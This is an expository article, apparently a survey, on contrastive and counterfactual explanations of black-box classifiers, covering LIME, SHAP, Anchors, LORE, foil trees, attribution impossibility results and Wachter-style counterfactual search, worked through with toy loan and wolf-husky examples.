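# Contrastive and counterfactual explanations of black-box classifiers, and their limits beyond yes-or-no decisions

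## Decisions, contrasts and kinds of reason

A contrastive explanation gives the reason something turned out one way rather than another. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have made it turn out differently. Computer scientists have built methods that automatically produce both kinds of explanation for programs whose workings are hidden or too complicated to follow.

A bank might use one such program to decide on loans. When the program turns down an application, the applicant asks why the loan was refused. Another program might sort photographs of animals. When it labels a photograph "dog", the person who took it asks why the animal is not a cat. The two questions look similar, but it is less clear whether one method can answer both. Explaining why requires a few definitions.

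### Classifiers, scores and boundaries

Both programs are classifiers as Amgoud and Cooper (2026) define the term in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*. Their definition uses a finite set of features and a finite set of at least two classes. Features are measured properties of an input, such as income or the brightness of one pixel, and each has a range of possible values. An instance gives every feature a value, and a classifier is a function that assigns each possible instance to one class and leaves no class empty. The definition applies even if no one can read the function. A classifier is a black box when an outsider can submit inputs and see the resulting classes, but either cannot inspect the computation or cannot understand it.

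Many classifiers first compute a number, the score, and then compare it with a threshold. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a toy lender of this type, with two features in dollars:

score = annual salary + 5 × bank balance − 225,000

The lender grants the loan if the score is at least zero. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank scores −25,000, so the lender refuses the loan. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier switches from one class to another. Here it is a straight line on a chart of salary against balance.

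An explanation of a score may not explain the decision. According to *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023), methods that rank features by importance explain the predicted score, while counterfactuals explain the decision, and a feature with a large weight may have no effect on the outcome. In the toy lender example, a balance of $40,000 contributes 200,000 points to the score of an applicant with a salary of $300,000, but the applicant could empty the account and still get the loan.

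### Why this rather than that

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Tim Miller, 2018) surveys more than 250 publications on explanation from philosophy and the social sciences, because Miller thought computer scientists were relying on their own intuitions about what makes an explanation good. One of his main findings is that when people ask why an event P happened, they are asking why P happened rather than some other event Q, which they often leave unspoken. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil.

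His example is the question "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" If the asker means "rather than leave it closed", then "Because she was hot" is a good answer. If the asker means "rather than turn on the air conditioning", that answer fails, since being hot would explain either action. It fails for the same reason if the asker means "rather than open the window"; a better answer then might be that the window was stuck. A good answer depends on the foil, even though Elizabeth's reasons are the same in each case.

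People, unlike programs, are good at guessing a foil from wording and tone, and Miller doubts that a program can always get the foil from the user. He also reports Lipton's argument that if "why P?" is read by default as "why P rather than not-P?", a full answer would have to list all the causes of P. In the loan example, the only class other than "refused" is "approved", so the lender need not guess which other class the applicant has in mind. For a classifier with a hundred animals, "not a dog" covers ninety-nine classes. Technical papers differ on how to handle this. In *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026), a contrastive explanation identifies what would lead to any class other than the one given, whereas *Why this and not that?* (2025) starts from the question "Why P, but not Q?", with a particular Q. For a yes-or-no classifier, the two definitions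 are equivalent.

Even a loan decision can have other foils. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who distinguish contrasts between properties of one object, between objects, and over time. A refused applicant might want to know why she was refused when a colleague was not, or why she was refused this year but approved last year. Van Bouwel and Weber also deny that every why-question has an implicit foil. They think some people are simply curious how a fact fits into the world and want the whole causal chain, but Miller agrees with the majority view that there is always a foil.

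Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* defends a causal model, on which explaining a phenomenon means giving its cause. But an event has many causes, and most of them explain nothing to the person asking. His rule for choosing among them, now known as the difference condition, is that to explain why P rather than Q, one must cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of Q's failure to happen. Lipton's *Making a Difference* illustrates this with a famine in India. The drought explains why there was a famine this year rather than in other years, when the rains came. It does not explain why the famine struck India rather than another country that also had a drought. The government's failure to build up food reserves could explain that, but only if the other country had reserves.

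David Lewis had proposed a weaker rule, under which a cause of P explains why P happened rather than Q if it would not have been a cause of Q, had Q occurred. By this rule, Monash's invitation explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford in 1979. Lipton objects that the invitation would still count as an explanation even if Oxford had also invited him, since an invitation to Monash would never have been a cause of going to Oxford. Intuitively, it would then no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The difference condition gives the right result because it requires the absence of a corresponding event, here an invitation from Oxford.

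The condition applies quite easily to classifiers. Miller imagines one that sorts arthropods by their legs, eyes, wings and stingers. An explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" rather than "spider" could cite only the number of legs, since beetles have six and spiders have eight. The number of legs can't explain why it chose "beetle" rather than "fly", because in Miller's simplified table the two differ only in the number of eyes, two for the beetle and five for the fly.

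Lipton admits that the account is too simple. Real cases seldom differ in just one cause, and he has no rule for choosing among several. A spider and a beetle, for example, differ in legs, eyes and wings. *Rethinking Explanations* (2026) translates the condition into a logic for describing concepts and concludes that citing differences alone may not explain the contrast, so it also requires similarity between the two sides. *Why this and not that?* builds in similarity by putting as much of the two explanations as possible into a shared part. Both follow Lipton's own remark that a contrastive question makes sense only when fact and foil have largely similar histories.

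For classifiers, the most important gap in the condition is that it works smoothly only when there are two actual cases to compare. Lipton's standard example compares Smith, who developed paresis, a late consequence of syphilis, with Jones, who did not. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, that difference explains the contrast. But Lipton says Jones is a stand-in, and that we would rather compare Smith with himself in a nearby possible world where he stays healthy. Nobody can observe that world, but anyone who can query a classifier can make the equivalent comparison by altering an input slightly and resubmitting it until the classifier returns another class. This largely explains why counterfactuals became so popular as explanations of black boxes. It also means that these explanations are about a function and its inputs, not about people.

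### An outcome, an input and a cause

The word "counterfactual" has caused much confusion. Miller notes that some authors use it for the foil, and Mertes, Karle and colleagues (2022) observe in *Alterfactual Explanations* that people often conflate contrastive with counterfactual explanations. For the toy lender's applicant, the foil is a different outcome, approval, while the counterfactual is a different input, an application with a salary of $100,000 instead of $75,000. The cause in the world might be a promotion, which the lender's formula does not include.

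A true counterfactual can also leave out much about the classifier, because it gives one change that would alter the decision and doesn't show how the features it holds fixed affect that decision. Mertes and colleagues give the example "if your income was higher, you would be creditworthy", which is compatible with a classifier that ignores skin colour or with one that applies a stricter standard to people of some skin colours.

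The trouble gets worse when an applicant treats the counterfactual as advice. Karimi and colleagues work this out for the toy lender. Either $25,000 more in salary or $5,000 more in the bank would raise the applicant's score to zero. But if people in this applicant's position save 30 per cent of what they earn, a raise of $10,000, to $85,000, also adds $3,000 to the balance. The score is then 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 − 225,000, which is zero. An applicant who followed the salary counterfactual would hold out for a raise of $25,000, two and a half times as large as necessary.

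The advice in that example is wasteful but works. Counterfactual advice can also fail. In another example from the same authors, a farming team wants a better rice harvest and can choose only where to put the paddy. A counterfactual might recommend higher ground. But temperature falls with altitude, by about one degree Celsius per hundred metres in the example, and the colder air may cancel the gain and leave the prediction unchanged. Their general result is that acting on a counterfactual guarantees the promised outcome only if the changed features have no effect on any other features. This result counts against a common practice, described in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), of treating features as if each could be changed independently while the classifier stays fixed.

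Income and length of employment do not change independently. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) imagine a lender that considers these two features and tells an applicant to earn more. He could follow that advice in two ways. If he moves to a better-paid job, his length of employment resets to zero, and he may still fall short. If he stays in his job and waits for a raise, both features increase together, so a smaller raise is enough.

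A change that reverses a refusal also may not make the applicant any better at repaying. In *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) criticize most methods for advising refused applicants because they aim only to change the prediction. For example, someone who opens dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score may satisfy the classifier without becoming more likely to pay on time. Once enough people do this, the predictions get worse, the lender retrains the classifier, and the old advice stops working.

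The counterfactual "With a salary of $100,000 and the same balance, the lender would have approved" is still a correct statement about the formula, and someone who wants to check or contest the decision may need nothing more. Advising the applicant also requires a causal model of their finances, which no number of queries to the black box can provide. Karimi and colleagues propose searching over actions instead of feature values, which is sensible when such a model is available, but *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* assumes that the true model is unknown.

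### One applicant, or every animal that size

"Your income was 10,000 short" is a local reason, which is meant to hold only for one input or inputs close to it. It is true of an applicant to the toy lender who earns $90,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, but someone with the same salary and $28,000 in the bank gets the loan. "Too big to be a cat" is a category-level reason, which is meant to hold for every input with the stated property. It means that the classifier never labels anything of this size a cat, whatever its ears, coat or whiskers are like. The toy lender's decisions have no category-level reason based on low income, since even an applicant who earns nothing qualifies with $45,000 in the bank. Whether the animal classifier's decisions have one based on size depends on how it computes its classes, and can't be inferred from the fact that real cats are small.

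Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing counterfactual methods produce local reasons. A local reason may be enough for the refused applicant, who only wants to know about her own application. But the person with the photograph asked about cats in general. A local reason could accurately identify a few pixels that, if changed, would have made the classifier label this dog a cat, but it is hard to see what anyone would learn from that about the next photograph. The question is when, if ever, a method that finds local reasons also supplies a reason that holds for the whole category.

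## A second model fitted around one decision: the husky and the wolf

The usual way to get a local reason out of a black box is to fit a simpler model, called a surrogate, that imitates it near one input, and then read the reason off the surrogate. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method for building a surrogate, LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". "Model-agnostic" means that LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on any classifier. The hope is that a classifier too complicated to summarize as a whole will still behave simply near any one input.

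### From patches to weights

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a 0.90 probability of showing a wolf. LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many altered copies, keeping a random selection of patches in each and greying out the rest. It submits every copy to the classifier and records the wolf probability. Finally, it fits a linear model, which predicts that probability by adding up a fixed weight for each patch present, and these weights are the explanation. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit, and only a limited number of patches may have a weight.

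Ribeiro and colleagues write this as a minimization problem:

explanation of x = the g in G that minimizes L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the photograph, f is the classifier's wolf probability, and G is the set of candidate surrogates, in this case linear models. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. It is zero if the surrogate g uses at most K patches and infinite if it uses more, so K is a hard limit. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

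L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

The sum runs over the altered copies. For each one, z is the image that the classifier receives, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which patches are present. The squared term is the surrogate's error on that copy. The factor πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, at a rate set by the width σ. Finding the exact minimum would take too long, so LIME first picks K patches with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then calculates their weights by least squares.

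A photograph with only two patches, the snow and the animal's face, can show when this works. Two hypothetical classifiers both give the full photograph a wolf probability of 0.90. The additive classifier starts at 0.15 and adds 0.70 if the snow is visible and 0.05 if the face is visible. The joint classifier starts at 0.10 and adds 0.80 only if both are visible. The table shows what each classifier returns for the four possible copies, and what a linear fit predicts if all four count equally.

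| Visible patches | Additive classifier | Linear fit | Joint classifier | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Snow only | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Face only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

For the additive classifier, the fit recovers the weights 0.70 and 0.05 exactly. For the joint classifier, it gives snow and face 0.40 each. Removing the snow lowers the probability by 0.80, twice the drop a reader would expect from its weight. A classifier in which each patch adds 0.40 independently would get the same weights, so the reader can't tell from them that the two patches work only together.

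Giving more weight to nearby copies changes these numbers without solving the problem. If each missing patch cuts a copy's influence to a third, the fit gives snow and face 0.60 each, so the patch weights depend partly on σ. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear surrogate may be unfaithful where the classifier is strongly non-linear. They suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the altered copies and reporting it to the user. For the joint classifier, the equally weighted fit is off by 0.20 on every copy, which would be a useful warning. They also point out that patches cannot explain some classifiers, such as one that labels sepia photographs "retro".

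### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier to test whether LIME helps people recognize one. They chose its 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

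The participants were 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten of the classifier's predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. The researchers then showed the students the same photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as a feature the classifier might use.

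Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned the snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow. The students also looked at the photographs a second time, and there was no comparison group that did so without explanations. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from thinking longer, though probably not all of it did.

The students' conclusion went beyond what LIME had computed. Each explanation applied to one photograph, but the students inferred from several of them that snow makes the classifier output "wolf" in general, which is close to a category-level reason. They were right because the researchers had built the classifier to work that way. If snow had mattered only when the animal was standing, and all ten animals had been standing, the explanations could have looked the same and the general conclusion would have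 been wrong.

Another of their examples, a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, had a flaw that nobody planted. It was 94 per cent accurate on posts held back from training, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier was only 57.3 per cent accurate. A version trained without many of these accidental clues reached 69.0 per cent, even though it had done worse on the newsgroup posts.

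Ribeiro and colleagues then asked people without expertise in machine learning to choose the better of these two classifiers from a few explained examples. Most chose correctly, and they did better when a program picked the examples than when the examples were picked at random. The program selects a small set of inputs whose explanations together cover the features that matter most across many inputs, and it avoids near-duplicates. *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (Pedreschi, 2018) proposes a related "local-first" approach that merges local explanations into a global one. Both can reveal a pattern common among the explained inputs, but neither can rule out exceptions among the inputs it didn't examine.

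### Electric guitar rather than what?

Like the lender, the husky classifier chooses between only two classes, so the foil is never in doubt. When there are more classes, LIME explains each one separately. In an example from the same paper, Google's Inception network gives a photograph a 0.32 probability of "electric guitar", 0.24 of "acoustic guitar" and 0.21 of "Labrador". The guitar is acoustic, and Ribeiro and colleagues attribute the mistake to the fretboard, which LIME highlights for "electric guitar". But acoustic guitars have fretboards too. If the fretboard raises both guitar probabilities by the same amount, it helps explain why the network answered "electric guitar" rather than "Labrador", but not why it chose "electric guitar" over "acoustic guitar". A large weight for the chosen class doesn't show whether the same feature raises the probability of another class just as much.

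SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, leaves the same question open. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. SHAP compares the input with a baseline, such as a blank image or an average over the training data. The input's features can be added to the baseline one at a time, in any order. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. In the joint wolf classifier, with both patches grey as the baseline, snow adds nothing if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its value is 0.40. The face also gets 0.40, and the interaction is hidden again.

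As Lemhadri, Li and Hastie (2022) explain in *RbX*, the most common way of calculating SHAP's values amounts to fitting another additive surrogate. The values add up to the difference between the input's score and the baseline's, so they change with the baseline, and many problems have no natural one. The baseline is also a different input, so it can't serve as a foil, which is a different class. SHAP's values for "electric guitar" explain why that score differs from its baseline, but they don't show whether the same features raised the score for "acoustic guitar" just as much.

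If both surrogates use the same copies and the same patches, subtracting the foil's weights from the fact's weights gives exactly the linear fit to the difference between the two probabilities. But LIME may choose different patches for each class, and the subtraction doesn't recover interactions that the linear fits missed. *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees* (van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues, 2018) considers a similar shortcut, comparing how the features rank in the two lists, but rejects it because a feature can have the same rank for both classes even though the classifier uses it in entirely different ways.

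Their alternative is to build the foil into the surrogate. The user names the foil, or the method takes the second most likely class. The method generates or samples inputs around the original, labels them with the black box's outputs, and gives nearby inputs more weight, as LIME does. It then trains a decision tree, a flowchart of tests on features, on these inputs to separate the foil from all other classes. The original input ends up at an end point, or leaf, labelled "not the foil". The method finds the leaf labelled "the foil" that is the fewest tests away, removes the tests shared by the paths to the two leaves, and reports the remaining tests on the path to the foil.

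This nearly automates Lipton's difference condition, because it leaves out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. In Miller's example of the beetle and the fly, only the test of the eyes would remain.

Van der Waa and colleagues tested foil trees on four kinds of classifier for each of three small datasets, about irises, diabetes and heart disease. The average explanation had 1.33 conditions, and the trees agreed with the black boxes at an average F1 score of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. For three of the four diabetes classifiers, the method sometimes found no difference between fact and foil. The nearest foil leaf may also cover few inputs or be unreliable. The researchers suggest that a more distant, more accurate leaf could give a longer explanation that holds more generally.

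They had not yet tested the explanations on users, and one of their sample answers seems backwards. It explains why an iris is a setosa rather than a versicolor by saying that a versicolor would have petals no more than 0.8 centimetres wide, but setosas have the narrower petals.

### Rules instead of weights

Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) also use a local decision tree in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, but their method, LORE, handles only yes-or-no decisions, so it never has to choose a foil. They criticize LIME for scattering its samples at random, ignoring where the classifier's decisions change. LORE instead uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mixes and mutates inputs and keeps the best ones. Half of the search looks for inputs close to the original that get the same decision, and the other half looks for close inputs that get the opposite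 decision, which concentrates the samples near the decision boundary.

LORE extracts from the tree a rule that explains the decision and a set of counterfactual rules describing changes that would reverse it. In one example, a 22-year-old with no job and no car asks for a loan of 10,000. The rule is that the lender refuses applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and want more than 5,000. According to the counterfactual rules, the lender would approve someone over 25 who asked for no more than 5,000, or someone with a clerical job and a car. These rules describe ranges of inputs, whereas a search for the smallest change to one application returns a single altered input.

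On a standard set of German credit records, LORE's trees imitated the black boxes with an average F1 score of 0.988 on the inputs used to fit them, while a single tree fitted to all the test applicants at once scored 0.571. The advantage was smaller on the applicants whose decisions needed explaining, where LORE's tree agreed with the black box in 92.5 per cent of cases and the single tree in 88.0 per cent. For about one applicant in thirteen, LORE therefore derived its reasons from a tree that disagreed with the black box about that applicant.

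In *Anchors* (2018), LIME's creators, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, raise a different objection to it. They argue that a reader can't tell which other inputs a set of local weights applies to. In their example, LIME gives the word "not" a positive weight in a review that calls a film "not bad". A reader might expect "not" to have a positive influence in other reviews too, but it doesn't in "not good". They propose looking for an anchor, a rule that nearly guarantees the classifier's answer whatever the rest of the input is like. For example, the classifier will almost certainly label a review positive if it contains both "not" and "bad".

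Two numbers describe such a rule A for an input x, when z is a randomly altered copy of x:

precision of A = probability that f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A

coverage of A = probability that z satisfies A

Here f is the predicted class. The method searches for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, 0.95 in the paper. It starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time, using most of its queries on the most promising candidates. The method estimates precision from samples because nobody can calculate it exactly for an arbitrary black box. *Anchors* therefore guarantees only that the precision reaches the threshold with high probability, which *MAnchors* (2025) writes as at least 1 − δ, where δ is the permitted risk of error. According to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard program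 for text looks for the shortest rule instead of calculating coverage, since short rules tend to apply more widely.

Anchors can show the interaction that LIME and SHAP did not show. Suppose that both toy classifiers output "wolf" when the probability exceeds 0.5, and that each patch is visible in half the copies, independently of the other. For the additive classifier, the rule "snow is visible" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.5. For the joint classifier, the same rule has a precision of only 0.5, so the anchor has to be "snow and face are visible", which has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25.

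For a classifier trained on loans from the Lending Club website, one anchor is that a FICO credit score of 649 or below leads to the prediction "bad loan". That resembles a category-level reason, but it is only approximate, since up to one in twenty altered copies that meet the condition may get a different prediction. The measured failure rate also depends on how the method makes the copies. For photographs, it keeps the patches named in the rule and pastes another image over the rest. An anchor for "beagle" consisted of parts of the dog, and the network remained more than 90 per cent sure of "beagle" in pictures where the dog was underwater, in the sky or had a human body. These pictures, which Ribeiro and colleagues call bizarre, show that the network doesn't need legs to recognize a beagle, but they are poor evidence of how often the rule would fail on real photographs.

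An anchor may also apply to very few inputs. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods by Answer Set* (2024) measured anchors for several classifiers built from decision trees. The anchors' average precision always exceeded the 0.95 threshold. Their coverage could be fairly high for single trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, the most complex of the classifiers. And because any other class counts as a failure when precision is calculated, an anchor for "beagle" doesn't distinguish "rather than a basset hound" from "rather than a teapot".

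### Different runs, different methods

LIME chooses its altered copies at random, so explaining the same photograph twice can produce different weights. Ribeiro and colleagues call the method fairly robust to this because distant copies have little influence. With the additive toy classifier, any sample with enough variety gives 0.70 and 0.05, but with the joint one the weights depend on the sample. Suppose a run draws "snow only" once and each of the other three combinations twice. An equally weighted fit then gives snow 0.48 and the face 0.32. If the run instead draws "face only" once and the others twice, the two weights swap, and the face appears to matter more than the snow.

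More samples would bring both weights back to 0.40 and make the explanation stable, but it still wouldn't show the interaction. With 50 patches there are about a quadrillion possible copies, so even thousands of samples cover only a tiny fraction.

Two methods can also disagree because they test the classifier on different inputs. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that when LIME removes a word from a text, it removes every occurrence, whereas Anchors treats each occurrence separately. If a review uses "good" three times, the two methods test different versions of the review, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

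Other disagreements come from how the methods are defined. Lemhadri and colleagues note that SHAP always gives zero to a feature the classifier ignores, while LIME may not. But other researchers have shown that a variant of SHAP that accounts for correlations between features can give a large value to an irrelevant feature. All these methods rely on artificial inputs, so a developer could build a classifier that detects those inputs and handles them differently, concealing which features it uses on real data.

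Without independent knowledge of the classifier, it can be hard to tell which method to believe. In *LIME with the Cats and Dogs Dataset*, a student project at Carleton College, a neural network labelled a photograph of a cat in a box "carton". The label seemed reasonable, but LIME highlighted the cat as well as parts of the box and the background. The students couldn't tell whether the network had used the cat as evidence for "carton" or LIME had explained the network badly.

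Testing a method on classifiers that people can read avoids this difficulty. Ribeiro and colleagues did so in 2016 with classifiers that used at most ten words for any product review, and LIME found more than 90 per cent of those words on average. Later tests have been less favourable. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Guidotti in which rule-based methods failed to recover all the relevant features as the number of features grew, and weight-based methods missed features or weighted them wrongly. Stefanowski concludes that a surrogate can closely imitate a classifier's answers and still give the wrong reasons for them.

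Asking people which explanations they like doesn't solve the problem. Stefanowski reports a survey of 148 people who chose among three other methods for highlighting parts of animal photographs. Their choices correlated with the features they had said they expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes or an elephant's trunk. An explanation may be popular simply because it highlights what people would have looked at themselves.

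### A limit on what attributions can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some of these difficulties don't come from poor sampling. Their theorem applies to any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its values add up to the input's score minus the average score over the baseline. It is linear if, when the score is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's value depends only on its own function. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, but it does cover SHAP and integrated gradients, a method that adds up the score's rate of change along a line from the baseline to the input.

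Suppose a refused applicant wants to use her SHAP values to find out whether a higher income would raise or lower her score. She needs a test that gives the right answer for both kinds of classifier. Its sensitivity is its worst-case probability of being right when the score falls with income, and its specificity is the same probability when the score rises. The theorem says that for any test based only on the attributions,

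specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss already achieves this limit, with 0.5 for each. The test therefore can't guarantee better results than guessing.

A lender that considers only income shows why. The applicant's score is 0.5 and the average over the baseline is 0.3, so by completeness the SHAP value for income must be 0.2. Any other income-only lender with the same score for her and the same average would give the same value, even if one lender's score rises with income around her level and the other's falls. The 0.2 means that she scores above average, but it does not mean a raise would help. The general proof works the same way, keeping the classifier's behaviour near the input fixed and changing it elsewhere until the attribution takes any desired value.

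The proof requires a baseline that includes inputs outside the immediate neighbourhood of the case, and a set of possible classifiers flexible enough to bend in this way. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough, but linear classifiers aren't, so their attributions do show how the score responds. Even fairly simple classifiers can have misleading attributions, though. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for one-feature formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random and a suitable baseline, the attribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

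The theorem concerns the worst case, and Bilodeau and colleagues accept that it doesn't rule out that attributions may be more reliable for classifiers trained on real data. To test this, they trained networks on five datasets of tables, including one on credit approval, and three of images. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. LIME and simple gradients, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes, sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was close to guessing.

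That answers much of the objection for tables, but less of it for photographs. The image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, and changing one pixel rarely makes much difference to a photograph's label. These tests don't show whether LIME's weights for whole patches, such as the snow behind a husky, are equally uninformative.

SHAP's defenders can also reply that it was meant only to divide up the difference between a score and a baseline, which it does correctly, and never to predict the effect of a change. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but not of how people use it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference the theorem does not allow.

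*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) responds by scoring groups of features instead of single features. It proves that single-feature attributions can fail even for very simple functions if one group of features is correlated, and shows that group attributions can succeed. For example, no pair of separate weights describes the joint wolf classifier exactly, but a single score of 0.80 for "snow and face together" does.

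Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the classifier directly. This can take many queries. Suppose a watermark might appear in ten pixels, and the classifier's output changes no faster than its inputs. About 20,000 queries are enough to test whether changing those pixels by 5 per cent can shift the output by more than 1 per cent. The test detects a classifier this sensitive more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features, but a question about one specific change needs only one. To find out whether the husky would still be classified as a wolf without the snow, one can cover the snow and submit the photograph again.

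## Searching for the smallest change: law school grades, diabetes risk and a loan

Covering the snow and resubmitting the photograph tests a change that somebody already had in mind, but a refused applicant usually has none in mind and wants to know which change would have been enough. A program can search through altered versions of her application for the one closest to the original that gets a different decision. The answer has an advantage over a surrogate's weights because it reports an output that the classifier gave, so it is always true of the classifier, as Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019) point out in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. The difficulty is deciding what "closest" means.

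Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the search that most later methods build on. They mention an earlier method by Martens and Provost, which removed words from a web page until a classifier stopped labelling the page "adult". That method could only delete words, whereas the new one could raise or lower any number, such as an income or an exam score.

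### How the search works

Programmers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal weights to reduce its errors on known examples. Wachter and colleagues keep the weights fixed and adjust the input instead, until the output reaches a chosen target. They look for the altered input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original input, f(x′) is the output for the altered input x′, y′ is the target output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalizes missing the target, and the second penalizes moving far from the original. The weight λ sets how much the first penalty counts relative to the second. The program repeatedly raises λ and solves the problem again until the output is close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck at an answer that is better only than those near it, the program starts from several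 random inputs and keeps the best result.

A second toy lender, with amounts in thousands of dollars, shows the trade-off:

score = 0.05 × income − 0.10 × debt − 1.0

The lender approves if the score is at least zero. An applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 scores −0.5. Raising her income by 10 or cutting her debt by 5 would bring the score to zero.

Suppose that only income can change and that d is the change divided by 20. With λ = 1, the best solution is to change nothing, since missing the target adds 0.25 to the objective and reaching it adds 0.5. With λ = 5, the solution is an income of 48, which still scores −0.1. With λ = 50, it is 49.8. Larger values bring the answer arbitrarily close to 50 but never reach it, so the program has to accept a small miss or aim slightly past the boundary.

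The search follows the slope of the classifier's output, so whoever runs it needs the classifier's weights or enough queries to estimate the slope. But the applicant can use the answer without understanding how the lender computed it.

### The reason depends on the scale

In dollars, the change in income is twice as large as the change in debt. But a dollar of income need not count the same as a dollar of debt, and years of employment can't be compared with dollars at all. Wachter and colleagues therefore divide each feature's change by a measure of how much that feature varies among the people in the data:

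d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The sum runs over the features. MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of people's values from the feature's median. If five people earn 20, 30, 40, 60 and 200, the median is 40, the distances from it are 20, 10, 0, 20 and 160, and their median is 20. The one very high income hardly affects this figure, but it raises the standard deviation to about 66. Adding up absolute changes (the Manhattan distance) also tends to favour answers that change only a few features.

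The table shows how far away the applicant's two options are for two lenders that use the same formula but have different customers.

| Scale for income | Scale for debt | Distance if income rises by 10 | Distance if debt falls by 5 | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Income |
| 8 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.50 | Debt |

The applicant and the formula are the same in both rows, but the explanation changes because the spread of other people's incomes and debts differs. The explanation can also change with the type of distance. If the first lender used Euclidean distance, which squares the scaled changes before adding them up, the smallest change would be to earn 8 more and owe 1 less.

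For a linear score like this one, the smallest change by Manhattan distance is to the feature with the largest product of weight and scale, whatever the applicant's figures are. At the first lender, that product is 1.0 for income and 0.5 for debt. The search would therefore explain every refusal by income, even when an applicant earns 200 and owes 95 and most people would blame her debt.

Barocas and colleagues reported in 2019 that most researchers had adopted this distance, but they called scaling by the training data "somewhat arbitrary" from the applicant's point of view. A year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income under one lender's data and $10,000 under a competitor's. They would rather measure how much money, effort or time a change would take the applicant, but they admit that this differs between people and that lenders don't know it. Wachter and colleagues offer their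 distance only as a sensible first choice, to be refined for each task.

The explanation also doesn't show how widely the reason holds. An applicant with an income of 15 and no debt scores −0.25, and the search finds that she needed to earn 5 more. This lender refuses everyone who earns less than 20, however little they owe, so the reason for her refusal applies to a whole category of people. The applicant who earns 40 receives the same kind of explanation about income, although no such rule covers her, since people with that income get loans if they owe no more than 10.

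### Law school grades and diabetes risk

Wachter and colleagues tried their method on data about law students. They trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average (GPA) and score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT). The data record race only as white or black, and classifiers trained on them are biased against black students. The researchers asked what would have to change about each of five students for the network to predict an average grade.

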